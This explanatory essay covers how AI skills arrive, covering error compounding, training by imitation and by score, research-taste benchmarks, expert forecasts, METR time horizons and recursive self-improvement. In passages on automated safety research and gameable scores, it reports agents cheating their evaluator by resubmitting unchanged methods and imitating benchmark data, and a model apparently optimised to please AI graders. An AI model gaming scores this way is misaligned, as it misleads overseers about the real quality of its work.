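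If a project has 50 steps and every one must go right, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would finish about 36% of projects (0.98⁵⁰). At 99% per step the success rate is about 60%, and at 99.9% it is about 95%. To finish nine projects out of ten, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

Real agents can do considerably better than this, mainly because they can find and repair mistakes. When code crashes, the error message goes back into the model's input and the agent can try again. If an agent with a 2% error rate repairs four errors out of five, only 0.4% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of finishing 50 steps correctly rises from 36% to 82%. In the July RLI runs, the reviewing agent opens the files and compares them with the brief as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises its work until the reviewer is satisfied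 or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results, because agents working alone tended to overrate their own output.

Mistakes are also not spread evenly. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of all projects and errs on 4% of steps in the other half. It still gets 98% of steps right on average, but it would complete about 56% of 50-step projects, because its errors are concentrated in projects that would mostly fail anyway.

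This may partly explain why the Center found that success rates on the RLI stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took professionals longer. If every extra hour of work brought the same additional risk, agents would do much worse on 60-hour projects than on 5-hour ones. The kind of work mattered more than its length. Current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

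Mistakes can be repaired only if the reviewer recognises them. The Center built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it until its overall verdict on earlier models matched theirs. On two newer models, the judge accepted far too much work. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.3%, though it ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center blames the judge's weakness at operating professional software, which also limits the agents doing the work. For example, a reviewer has to open the 3D file to discover that the bathroom picture is a fake.

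If an agent makes errors on 2% of steps and its reviewer cannot detect half of them, at least 1% of steps will remain wrong, and the chance of getting 50 steps right in a row cannot exceed about 60%. Access to the evidence does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had access to the empty answers but still misidentified their cause.

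## Why some skills reach AI early and others late

AI has succeeded quickly at some paid coding projects but failed at paid music transcription, probably largely because of how models acquire skills. Developers first train a model to imitate recorded human work, then have it practise on tasks that a program or a person can score. Models tend to acquire a skill early when there is plenty of material for both stages.

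### Imitating recorded work

In the first stage, called pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's values, written θ, to make the fragment that really came next more probable. Over the whole collection of text, it tries to make this sum as large as possible:

sum over all fragments of log P_θ(fragment, given the text before it)

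Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes add much more to the sum than uncertain guesses. The sum grows by 0.7 if the true next fragment was given a probability of 50%, and by 4.6 if it was given 1%.

A language model can learn to write a contract or solve an equation without explicit instruction, because predicting the next line of a good solution already requires some understanding of how to solve the problem. But the model learns only from what people wrote down. A physics paper contains the calculation that worked and usually leaves out the failed attempts, along with the conversation that persuaded the author to drop them. A model can therefore learn what a finished paper looks like well before it can do the research behind one. It also learns people's mistakes, because it is trained to predict what they would write.

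### Practising for a score

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The quantity to be raised is the expected reward, which is the average score the model would get over all its possible answers:

J(θ) = sum over all answers y of P_θ(y) × R(y)

Here P_θ(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and R(y) is that answer's score. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0 and the model is right 10% of the time, J is 0.1. In the simplest case, where each possible answer has its own adjustable value, the strength of the push on that value is

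P_θ(y) × (R(y) − J)

Training makes answers that score above the current average more likely and those below it less likely. A large model uses the same parameters to produce many answers, so practice on one problem also helps with similar ones.

The push also depends on how often the model already gives the answer. For a right answer, the push is 0.25 if the model gives it half the time and about 0.01 if the model gives it 1% of the time. If the model gives it once in a million attempts, a developer would need around a million attempts to see it. Imitation comes first because it raises the chance of a good attempt from practically zero to a level that practice can build on.

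All of this assumes a score that is accurate, quick and hard to fool. Suppose one approach to a problem succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. With a perfect grader, about 200 attempts at each would show the difference fairly clearly. If the grader is right only with probability a, the measured gap shrinks to 2a − 1 times its true size, and the number of attempts needed grows by a factor of about 1/(2a − 1)². With a grader who is right 62% of the time, each approach would need about 3,500 attempts. Random errors like these increase the practice needed, but they average out over enough attempts.

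Slow feedback is harder to fix with money. If a result takes a year to arrive, a developer gets ten rounds of learning in a decade, no matter how many computers it has. Long tasks also give less informative feedback. A project with 199 good steps and one fatal mistake receives only a single score of zero, which does not show where the mistake was.

A score the model can game is worse still, because more practice does more damage. If the grader passes polished wrong answers, and these are easier to produce than right ones, training will favour polish over correctness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misses what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's impression and does not establish how OpenAI trained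 the model, but a gameable score could produce that pattern.

### Search with a checker

A model can be useful even at a task it usually fails, as long as something can recognise a success. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts. When a program can check each answer, as with computer-checked proofs in mathematics, it can find any correct one. Without a checker, a person has 500 answers, of which about five are right, and picking one at random works 1% of the time, the same as a single attempt.

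People sometimes have an AI attempt a problem several times and take the most common answer. This works for a calculation with a single numerical result, as long as most of the attempts don't make the same mistake. It helps little with a research plan or a building design, because no two attempts will be alike.

Most real checkers are imperfect. If a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

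p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

A checker has to be stricter when correct answers are rarer. If only 1% of answers are right (p = 0.01), and the checker wrongly accepts 5% of the bad ones, only 17% of the answers it accepts are right. To raise that share above 90%, it could wrongly accept only about one bad answer in a thousand. The AI judge built for the Remote Labor Index accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human evaluators did, so even if it missed no good work, only about a third of the projects it accepted would have satisfied them.

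Search can also improve the model, because a developer can train it on the attempts that succeeded. If this raises p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, from 1% to 10%, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of success falls from 459 to 44.

### What makes a skill arrive early or late

Several properties of a skill follow from these mechanisms:

| Property | Favours early arrival | Favours late arrival |
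|---|---|---|
| Recorded work | Millions of public examples, as with computer code | Work that stays private or that nobody writes down |
| Checking | A program confirms the answer | Experts disagree about what is good |
| Feedback | A result within seconds or minutes | A result after months or years |
| Length | A single calculation | A long project with one verdict at the end |
| Learning on the job | The instructions contain everything needed | The work depends on what a team learned last month |
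| Physical contact | Text, images and code | Handling cloth, glassware or patients |
| Knowledge people cannot state | Plenty of recorded examples to learn from instead | Few examples and no clear score |

These are tendencies, so a skill can arrive early even when one of them works against it. Task length mattered less than one might expect, at least in the office tasks that Mertens and colleagues tested.

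AI's ability to learn on the job is changing quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. According to R&D World, every leading AI system scored below 1% when the benchmark launched, although people could solve every game. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's own software, later used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. ARC Prize acknowledges in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected people to keep exploring more efficiently than machines. But this was learning within one sitting. A new employee also has to retain what they learn for months, which games with fixed rules cannot test.

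Music transcription fits the table badly. Sheet music is plentiful and a musician can check a transcription by playing it, which should favor early arrival. But recordings matched note by note to a score may be much scarcer, or developers may have put little effort into a skill with a small market. The table leaves out commercial interest, which also affects which skills developers train.

### Moravec's and Polanyi's paradoxes

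Moravec noted in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers do as well as adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so people do both without noticing the difficulty, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels like hard work.

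In 2026 the paradox holds much better for manual skills than for seeing and hearing. Models now interpret speech and images reasonably well, though with odd gaps such as reading a clock, while robots still fail at most household tasks. The way models learn suggests a second explanation. Written text describes folding a shirt but does not record the forces in the fingers, and physical practice happens in real time. At two minutes an attempt, 500 attempts take a robot nearly 17 hours, and someone has to crumple the shirt again each time. Simulated practice is faster, but simulated shirts don't behave quite like real ones. If this explanation is right, physical skill should arrive sooner once recordings of it become plentiful and practice takes less time and effort, without waiting for a computer that matches the whole brain.

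The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how. Autor later named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain why computers had replaced some kinds of work and not others. Programmers had to state the rules for a task, so they could not automate tasks whose rules nobody could state.

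Skills that people cannot reduce to rules used to be hard to automate, but this is largely no longer true where enough examples exist. Nobody can write down the rules for a natural-sounding paragraph, yet models can produce one because they learn from examples. Skills remain hard to automate when people can neither explain them nor show them many times. In Epoch AI's trials on its own work, for instance, the strongest models did badly at picking up a style from a few examples. A professor's sense that a project is going nowhere may be a similar case, since it rarely appears in print and an abandoned project never shows whether the professor was right.

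### Research that comes with a score

Two experiments published in August 2026 tested AI on AI safety research, with and without an automatic score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten bad behaviours that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier results, propose a training method, write the code, train a small model for about half an hour, and send it to a separate evaluator.

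The evaluator measured how far the method had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on each of three to five benchmarks. It then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the results together before taking a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two of three benchmarks and none of it on the third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 53%. Agents could not see the test questions, and the evaluator disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

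For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

The comparison favours the agents because they saw their results and tried again, while each researcher submitted an idea once. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150, so luck helped. If 150 equally good methods had randomly varying scores, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the methods' true quality. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and on it the leading method still improved on the untrained model for all ten behaviours. So the improvements were real, though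 the margin over the researchers is uncertain.

Human guidance did not help. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents weren't especially imaginative. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique from the existing literature. When an idea takes half an hour to test, a researcher can apparently make a lot of progress with ordinary ideas and a good way to score them.

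The agents also tried to exploit the score, and Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score through noise, and in ten it wrote training data that imitated the benchmark. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour, through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The safeguards worked in this case, but they depended on people who knew in advance which tricks to look for.

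Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier study with a similar result. Nine Claude agents worked on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and they closed 97% of the measurable performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

### Research that has to be judged

Some research decisions have no score of this kind. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them from 1 to 5. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals.

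Experienced researchers agreed with the test's answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than guessing, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026 and found two near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, below it.

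Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently on 92 pairs, the expected top score would have been about 60%. Fable 5 showed some signs of doing more than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, and it reached 69% on pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favour the one that followed the question's wording most closely, despite instructions not to. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

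The human judgments in the test are shaky too. Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. If both were equally good judges making independent mistakes, each would have been right about 62% of the time, like the poor grader in the example above. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77% by keeping only clear preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, so the test leaves out most of the hard cases. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* noted that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models could not search the web. The researchers might do better with more time, and the models might do better with web access.

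The two studies differ in more than whether the task was doing research or having ideas. Chen's agents had to decide what to try next about 150 times per behaviour, and they decided well enough to beat experienced people. But they learned within the hour whether each decision had been good, and people had already chosen the behaviours and built the benchmarks. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls this kind of work "number-go-up tasks" and expects AI to take it over while people decide which numbers are worth raising.

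### Whether judgement is also learnable

That division of labour may not last. There are records of how papers were cited, how proposals were reviewed, and whether some research programmes succeeded or failed, so in principle a model could learn judgement from them in the same way it learned to write.

The best evidence for this view is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results. The model described each experiment in words, and a separate, fixed AI agent wrote and ran the code, so programming skill mattered little. Every participant had 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip to get the best result on a set problem in AI research. The models were compared with the best attempt by any of 24 human experts on each of eight tasks.

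The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what took them 40 hours. The uncertainty is wide, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Models' efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has not accelerated in the same way, doubling about every 14.6 months throughout.

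AI now has at least part of what researchers call taste. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick, clear feedback, and they set the problems themselves. Their results suggest that a model can learn judgement when its consequences show up within hours. They don't show whether a model can learn which problems are worth working on.

Political science shows a similar split between designing studies and choosing questions. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Graders compared these blind with condensed versions of papers by the political economist Jim Snyder. GPT-4's research designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models released in 2026 won more often than they lost. Their questions, though, mostly seemed less valuable than Snyder's. Hall and Myers also found that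 the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Models may not have learned to recognise an important question, or "important" may be too loosely defined in this field for anyone to learn it from grades.

When graders can't agree, citations are an obvious and plentiful substitute, but they reward fashionable topics and famous authors, which makes them easy to game. *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict which papers would gather citations faster. The models did badly, and *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure anyway.

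Another approach compares AI proposals with what researchers went on to do. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which were matched against papers from 2026. The models found the right topics and general methods but rarely the specific approaches that researchers pursued. This measure would penalise a model for a good idea that everyone else missed. But experts who reviewed the work without knowing its source gave the lowest ratings to proposals with no human counterpart, so few of them look like missed opportunities. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) relies less on the assumption that people's choices are correct. It compares models' preferred next steps with those of the researchers who wrote 19 papers, and only describes where they differ. The models often leaned towards scaling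 up or generalising a result.

A convincing test of the optimistic view would have a model choose between pairs of research directions before their outcomes are known, then score its choices by those outcomes rather than by expert preference. The test would need about 200 independent pairs to distinguish a model that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses. Outcomes could take a long time to arrive, but the test can use past decisions instead if the model's training data ends before their outcomes were known.

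A model could already be trained to forecast whether an experiment will work before anyone runs it, as Chen and colleagues suggest. In AI research, such forecasts can be scored within hours, so the model would have plenty to learn from. If it also got better at predicting the results of projects that take years, in fields it had not trained on, AI would probably learn to choose good questions fairly soon after the other skills. If it improved only on short experiments, slow feedback would remain a serious obstacle.

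## Whether full coverage is possible, and forecasts of when

AI can take decades longer to learn a skill when examples are scarce and feedback is slow, but that doesn't make the skill impossible to learn. To show that AI can never reach full coverage, someone would have to find a skill that no machine could ever have.

The human brain is the main evidence that AI could in principle cover every human cognitive skill. Each of those skills exists in some brain, which is a physical object that runs on about 20 watts. As far as anyone knows, the brain obeys the same laws as other matter, and a computer can in principle calculate what those laws predict as accurately as needed. A detailed enough simulation of a physicist's brain, connected to a keyboard, should therefore do physics as well as the physicist does. Nobody plans to build AI this way, and the thought experiment shows only that a machine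 with human skills would break no known physical law.

This argument doesn't show how much computing power full coverage would take or which methods would achieve it. Simulating a brain molecule by molecule would take vastly more computing power than exists. Evolution produced scientists, but training AI to imitate text and practise for a score may not. Someone could accept the argument and still expect full coverage to take centuries.

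### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, accepts that the brain is physical but denies that a computer can reproduce everything it does. He argues this in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), building on a 1961 paper by the philosopher J. R. Lucas. His argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

A formal system is a list of axioms and rules of deduction that a computer could apply. Suppose a formal system F is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. Because F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

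Suppose that a mathematician's ability to recognise mathematical truths is just the working of some F. The mathematician could study F, see that it is sound, and conclude that G is true. But F cannot prove G, so the mathematician can do something F cannot, which contradicts the supposition. Because this argument applies to any F, Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding is not computation. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that unknown physics acts in microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells.

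The usual reply is that the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. The human has an advantage only if they can see that F is consistent, which seems very doubtful for a system that captures everything a person can do in mathematics. Such a system would be far too large to check by reading it, and it may not be consistent, since mathematicians make mistakes. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that a person could be a machine and be unable to find out which one.

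Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and offered a second version of the argument in which they know that their settled methods are sound. In a 1995 review, the philosopher David Chalmers replied that this assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not the mind is a machine.

Even if Penrose were right, the effect on coverage would probably be small. Standard formal systems can capture the proofs mathematicians write, and no job requires people to recognise the Gödel sentence of their own mind. Language models also guess and make mistakes, much as people do, rather than only deducing theorems from fixed axioms.

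### Skills that need a body or a human being

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human expertise grows out of having a body and living among other people, so nobody can write it down as rules. Dreyfus was largely right about rules, but language models have since learned a good deal of everyday common sense from text without a body, so less depends on bodies than Dreyfus thought. Some knowledge, such as how a stuck valve feels, may still come only from handling things. But machines can have hands, so this is a problem of robotics and data rather than a limit in principle.

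Other work seems to need a human no matter how capable the machine is. A defendant may want a jury of people, and chess fans still pay to watch grandmasters even though a chess program on a phone can beat them. People care who does the work here, which protects the job but doesn't show that AI can't match the skill. The instructions in the big surveys of AI researchers exclude such cases.

### What AI researchers forecast in 2023

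If full coverage is possible in principle, the dispute is about when it will happen. The largest survey on this question ran in autumn 2023, about half a year after GPT-4 came out. It is now better evidence of how experts forecast than of when the events they forecast will happen.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Each researcher gave three estimates per question, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an event. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The headline dates are the years when the average curve reaches 50%, which can differ from the median researcher's answer.

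One question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The average forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Another was when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. For that, the average forecast reached 10% in 2037 but did not reach 50% until 2116.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the answers are 69 years apart, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they list several differences between the questions:

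- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Respondents to the question about occupations had first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back.
- Some may have counted physical work in occupations but not in tasks.
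- Some may have pictured employers actually replacing people, although both questions asked only about what would be feasible.

Physical work probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because the researchers surveyed also gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to wire a new house within 17 years. The hard cases and the confusion with adoption are likelier explanations. Small changes in question format also had large effects. Researchers who gave a year for each probability put the 50% date for every task 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away.

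When asked to name one of the last jobs to be automated, respondents most often chose computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). AI researchers may have overrated the difficulty of work like their own. They gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, ten years later than their forecast for wiring a house. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems. Robots still struggle to fold clothes, so the researchers got the order wrong as well as the dates.

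Two later surveys asked different questions, so neither shows how far the 2047 date has moved. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether these doubts apply to the approaches of 2026. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from a standing panel of several hundred experts. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked the experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each as closest to reality. On average, they expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario.

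### How long a task agents can finish

Many forecasters now prefer to extrapolate measurements. The most widely used come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human experts on a large set of software tasks and then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's *50% time horizon* is how long human experts take on the tasks that it has a 50% chance of completing. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes experts two hours.

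The newsletter Understanding AI gives the horizon as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A later post, *METR Time Horizons*, reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for more recent models.

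Half the time is a low standard for professional work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that tasks an agent can do half the time now become tasks it can do 80% of the time two doublings later, so the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. A simple curve with this property is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where t is the human time for the task and h is the 50% horizon. With a 12-hour horizon, an agent would succeed 80% of the time on 3-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 7 minutes.

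The curve starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and reaches tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours) on these dates. The earlier date in each range assumes that horizons double every four months, and the later one assumes every seven months.

| Success rate | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2027–2028 | 2028–2030 |
| 80% | 2028–2029 | 2029–2031 |
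| 99% | 2029–2032 | 2030–2034 |

These dates depend on several assumptions, including an uncertain starting point. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The range is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but seven weeks later she thought this was much too low.

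The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Still, a doubling may not always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

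The largest assumption is that other work resembles METR's software tasks, which are mostly self-contained and easy to mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added tasks that need more judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing tests, up from "clearly below" a year earlier.

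The gap is even larger in data from inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a benchmark-based estimate of the 80% horizon on 1 September, 26.7 hours, with what OpenAI and Google measured on their employees' real tasks. The benchmark figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's, so the real horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. Part of the gap arises because the employees did not always use the strongest models, but matching the models still leaves ratios of 33 and 41.

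Yet Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If both figures describe similar work, the 50% horizon is at least ten times the 80% horizon, compared with about four times in METR's tests. Agents at OpenAI seem to fail fairly often even on short tasks, and only a little more often on long ones, perhaps because some employees' requests are vague or impossible. If more than one request in five were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. The 80% horizon would then be a poor measure of how long a task agents can handle, though it would still be a reason to check their work.

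### METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the public part of the evidence. METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to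 AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Extrapolating the estimate also assumes that a point on the index means as much at 174 as at 130, and that gains on tests with clear answers carry over to other work.

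A one-time jump in AI capabilities would be less dramatic than a lasting increase in the speed of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no other change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. A single change has caused an acceleration before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates it to the months when reasoning models arrived, and *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that it came from developers quickly scaling up reinforcement learning until it used about as much compute as pretraining, which they can do only once.

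### What pretraining loss measures

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions. *Pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each next fragment of text it has not seen, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

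In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code. It fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and has fallen by about 14% a year since.

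*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. At the Epoch index's usual pace, that gap is about a year and a half of progress that does not show up in the loss figures.

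The sudden fall may also be OpenAI catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that the gains from two years of ordinary research then arrived all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. Mowshowitz also raises two possible flaws in the data. OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the set of test code is small. Extrapolating the new slope assumes that OpenAI has found a way to improve faster, rather than just caught up.

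General capability indexes have not broken their trend in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers, so a model with much better pretraining might gain less from extended reasoning than older ones did. None of these measurements covers the whole range of human skills or has a level that marks full coverage.

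### The case that AI research will speed itself up

The strongest reason to expect full coverage soon is that AI is learning to do AI research. Better models could do more of the research that produces still better models, a process called *recursive self-improvement*.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's estimate implies. Capability grows through larger training runs and better methods. If each contributes half of the usual growth, and AI doubles the total pace while training compute grows at its usual rate, methods must improve three times as fast as usual. If methods contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

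Research also needs computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

pace of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power fixed, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so today it takes more, perhaps ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra writes that if this keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, within a year.

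Whether AI progress compounds depends on how quickly discoveries get harder and how much experiments limit research. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but also doubles the research AI can do. Each doubling then takes 75% as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next takes 9, and infinitely many would fit within four years. In reality, something would interrupt them. If computing power for experiments stays fixed, however, doubling the labour raises the pace of research only 1.41 times. Each doubling then takes 6% longer than the last, so progress slows.

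Kwa (2026) offers some evidence about these limits, based on Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took up half of research time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, output could at most double even if coding took no time, because people would spend the whole day on the other half. An eightfold rise in merged code suggests that the bottleneck isn't strict, and Kwa estimates that researchers became more than twice as productive. However, Kwa assumed that the new code is as good as the old. A commenter on Kwa's note described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones no more often.

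OpenAI's account is similarly mixed. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But it expects overall progress to lag behind measures such as the amount of code written, and people at the company still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Models were weakest at this kind of judgement on METR's new tasks.

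### Compute, data, the outside world and normal technology

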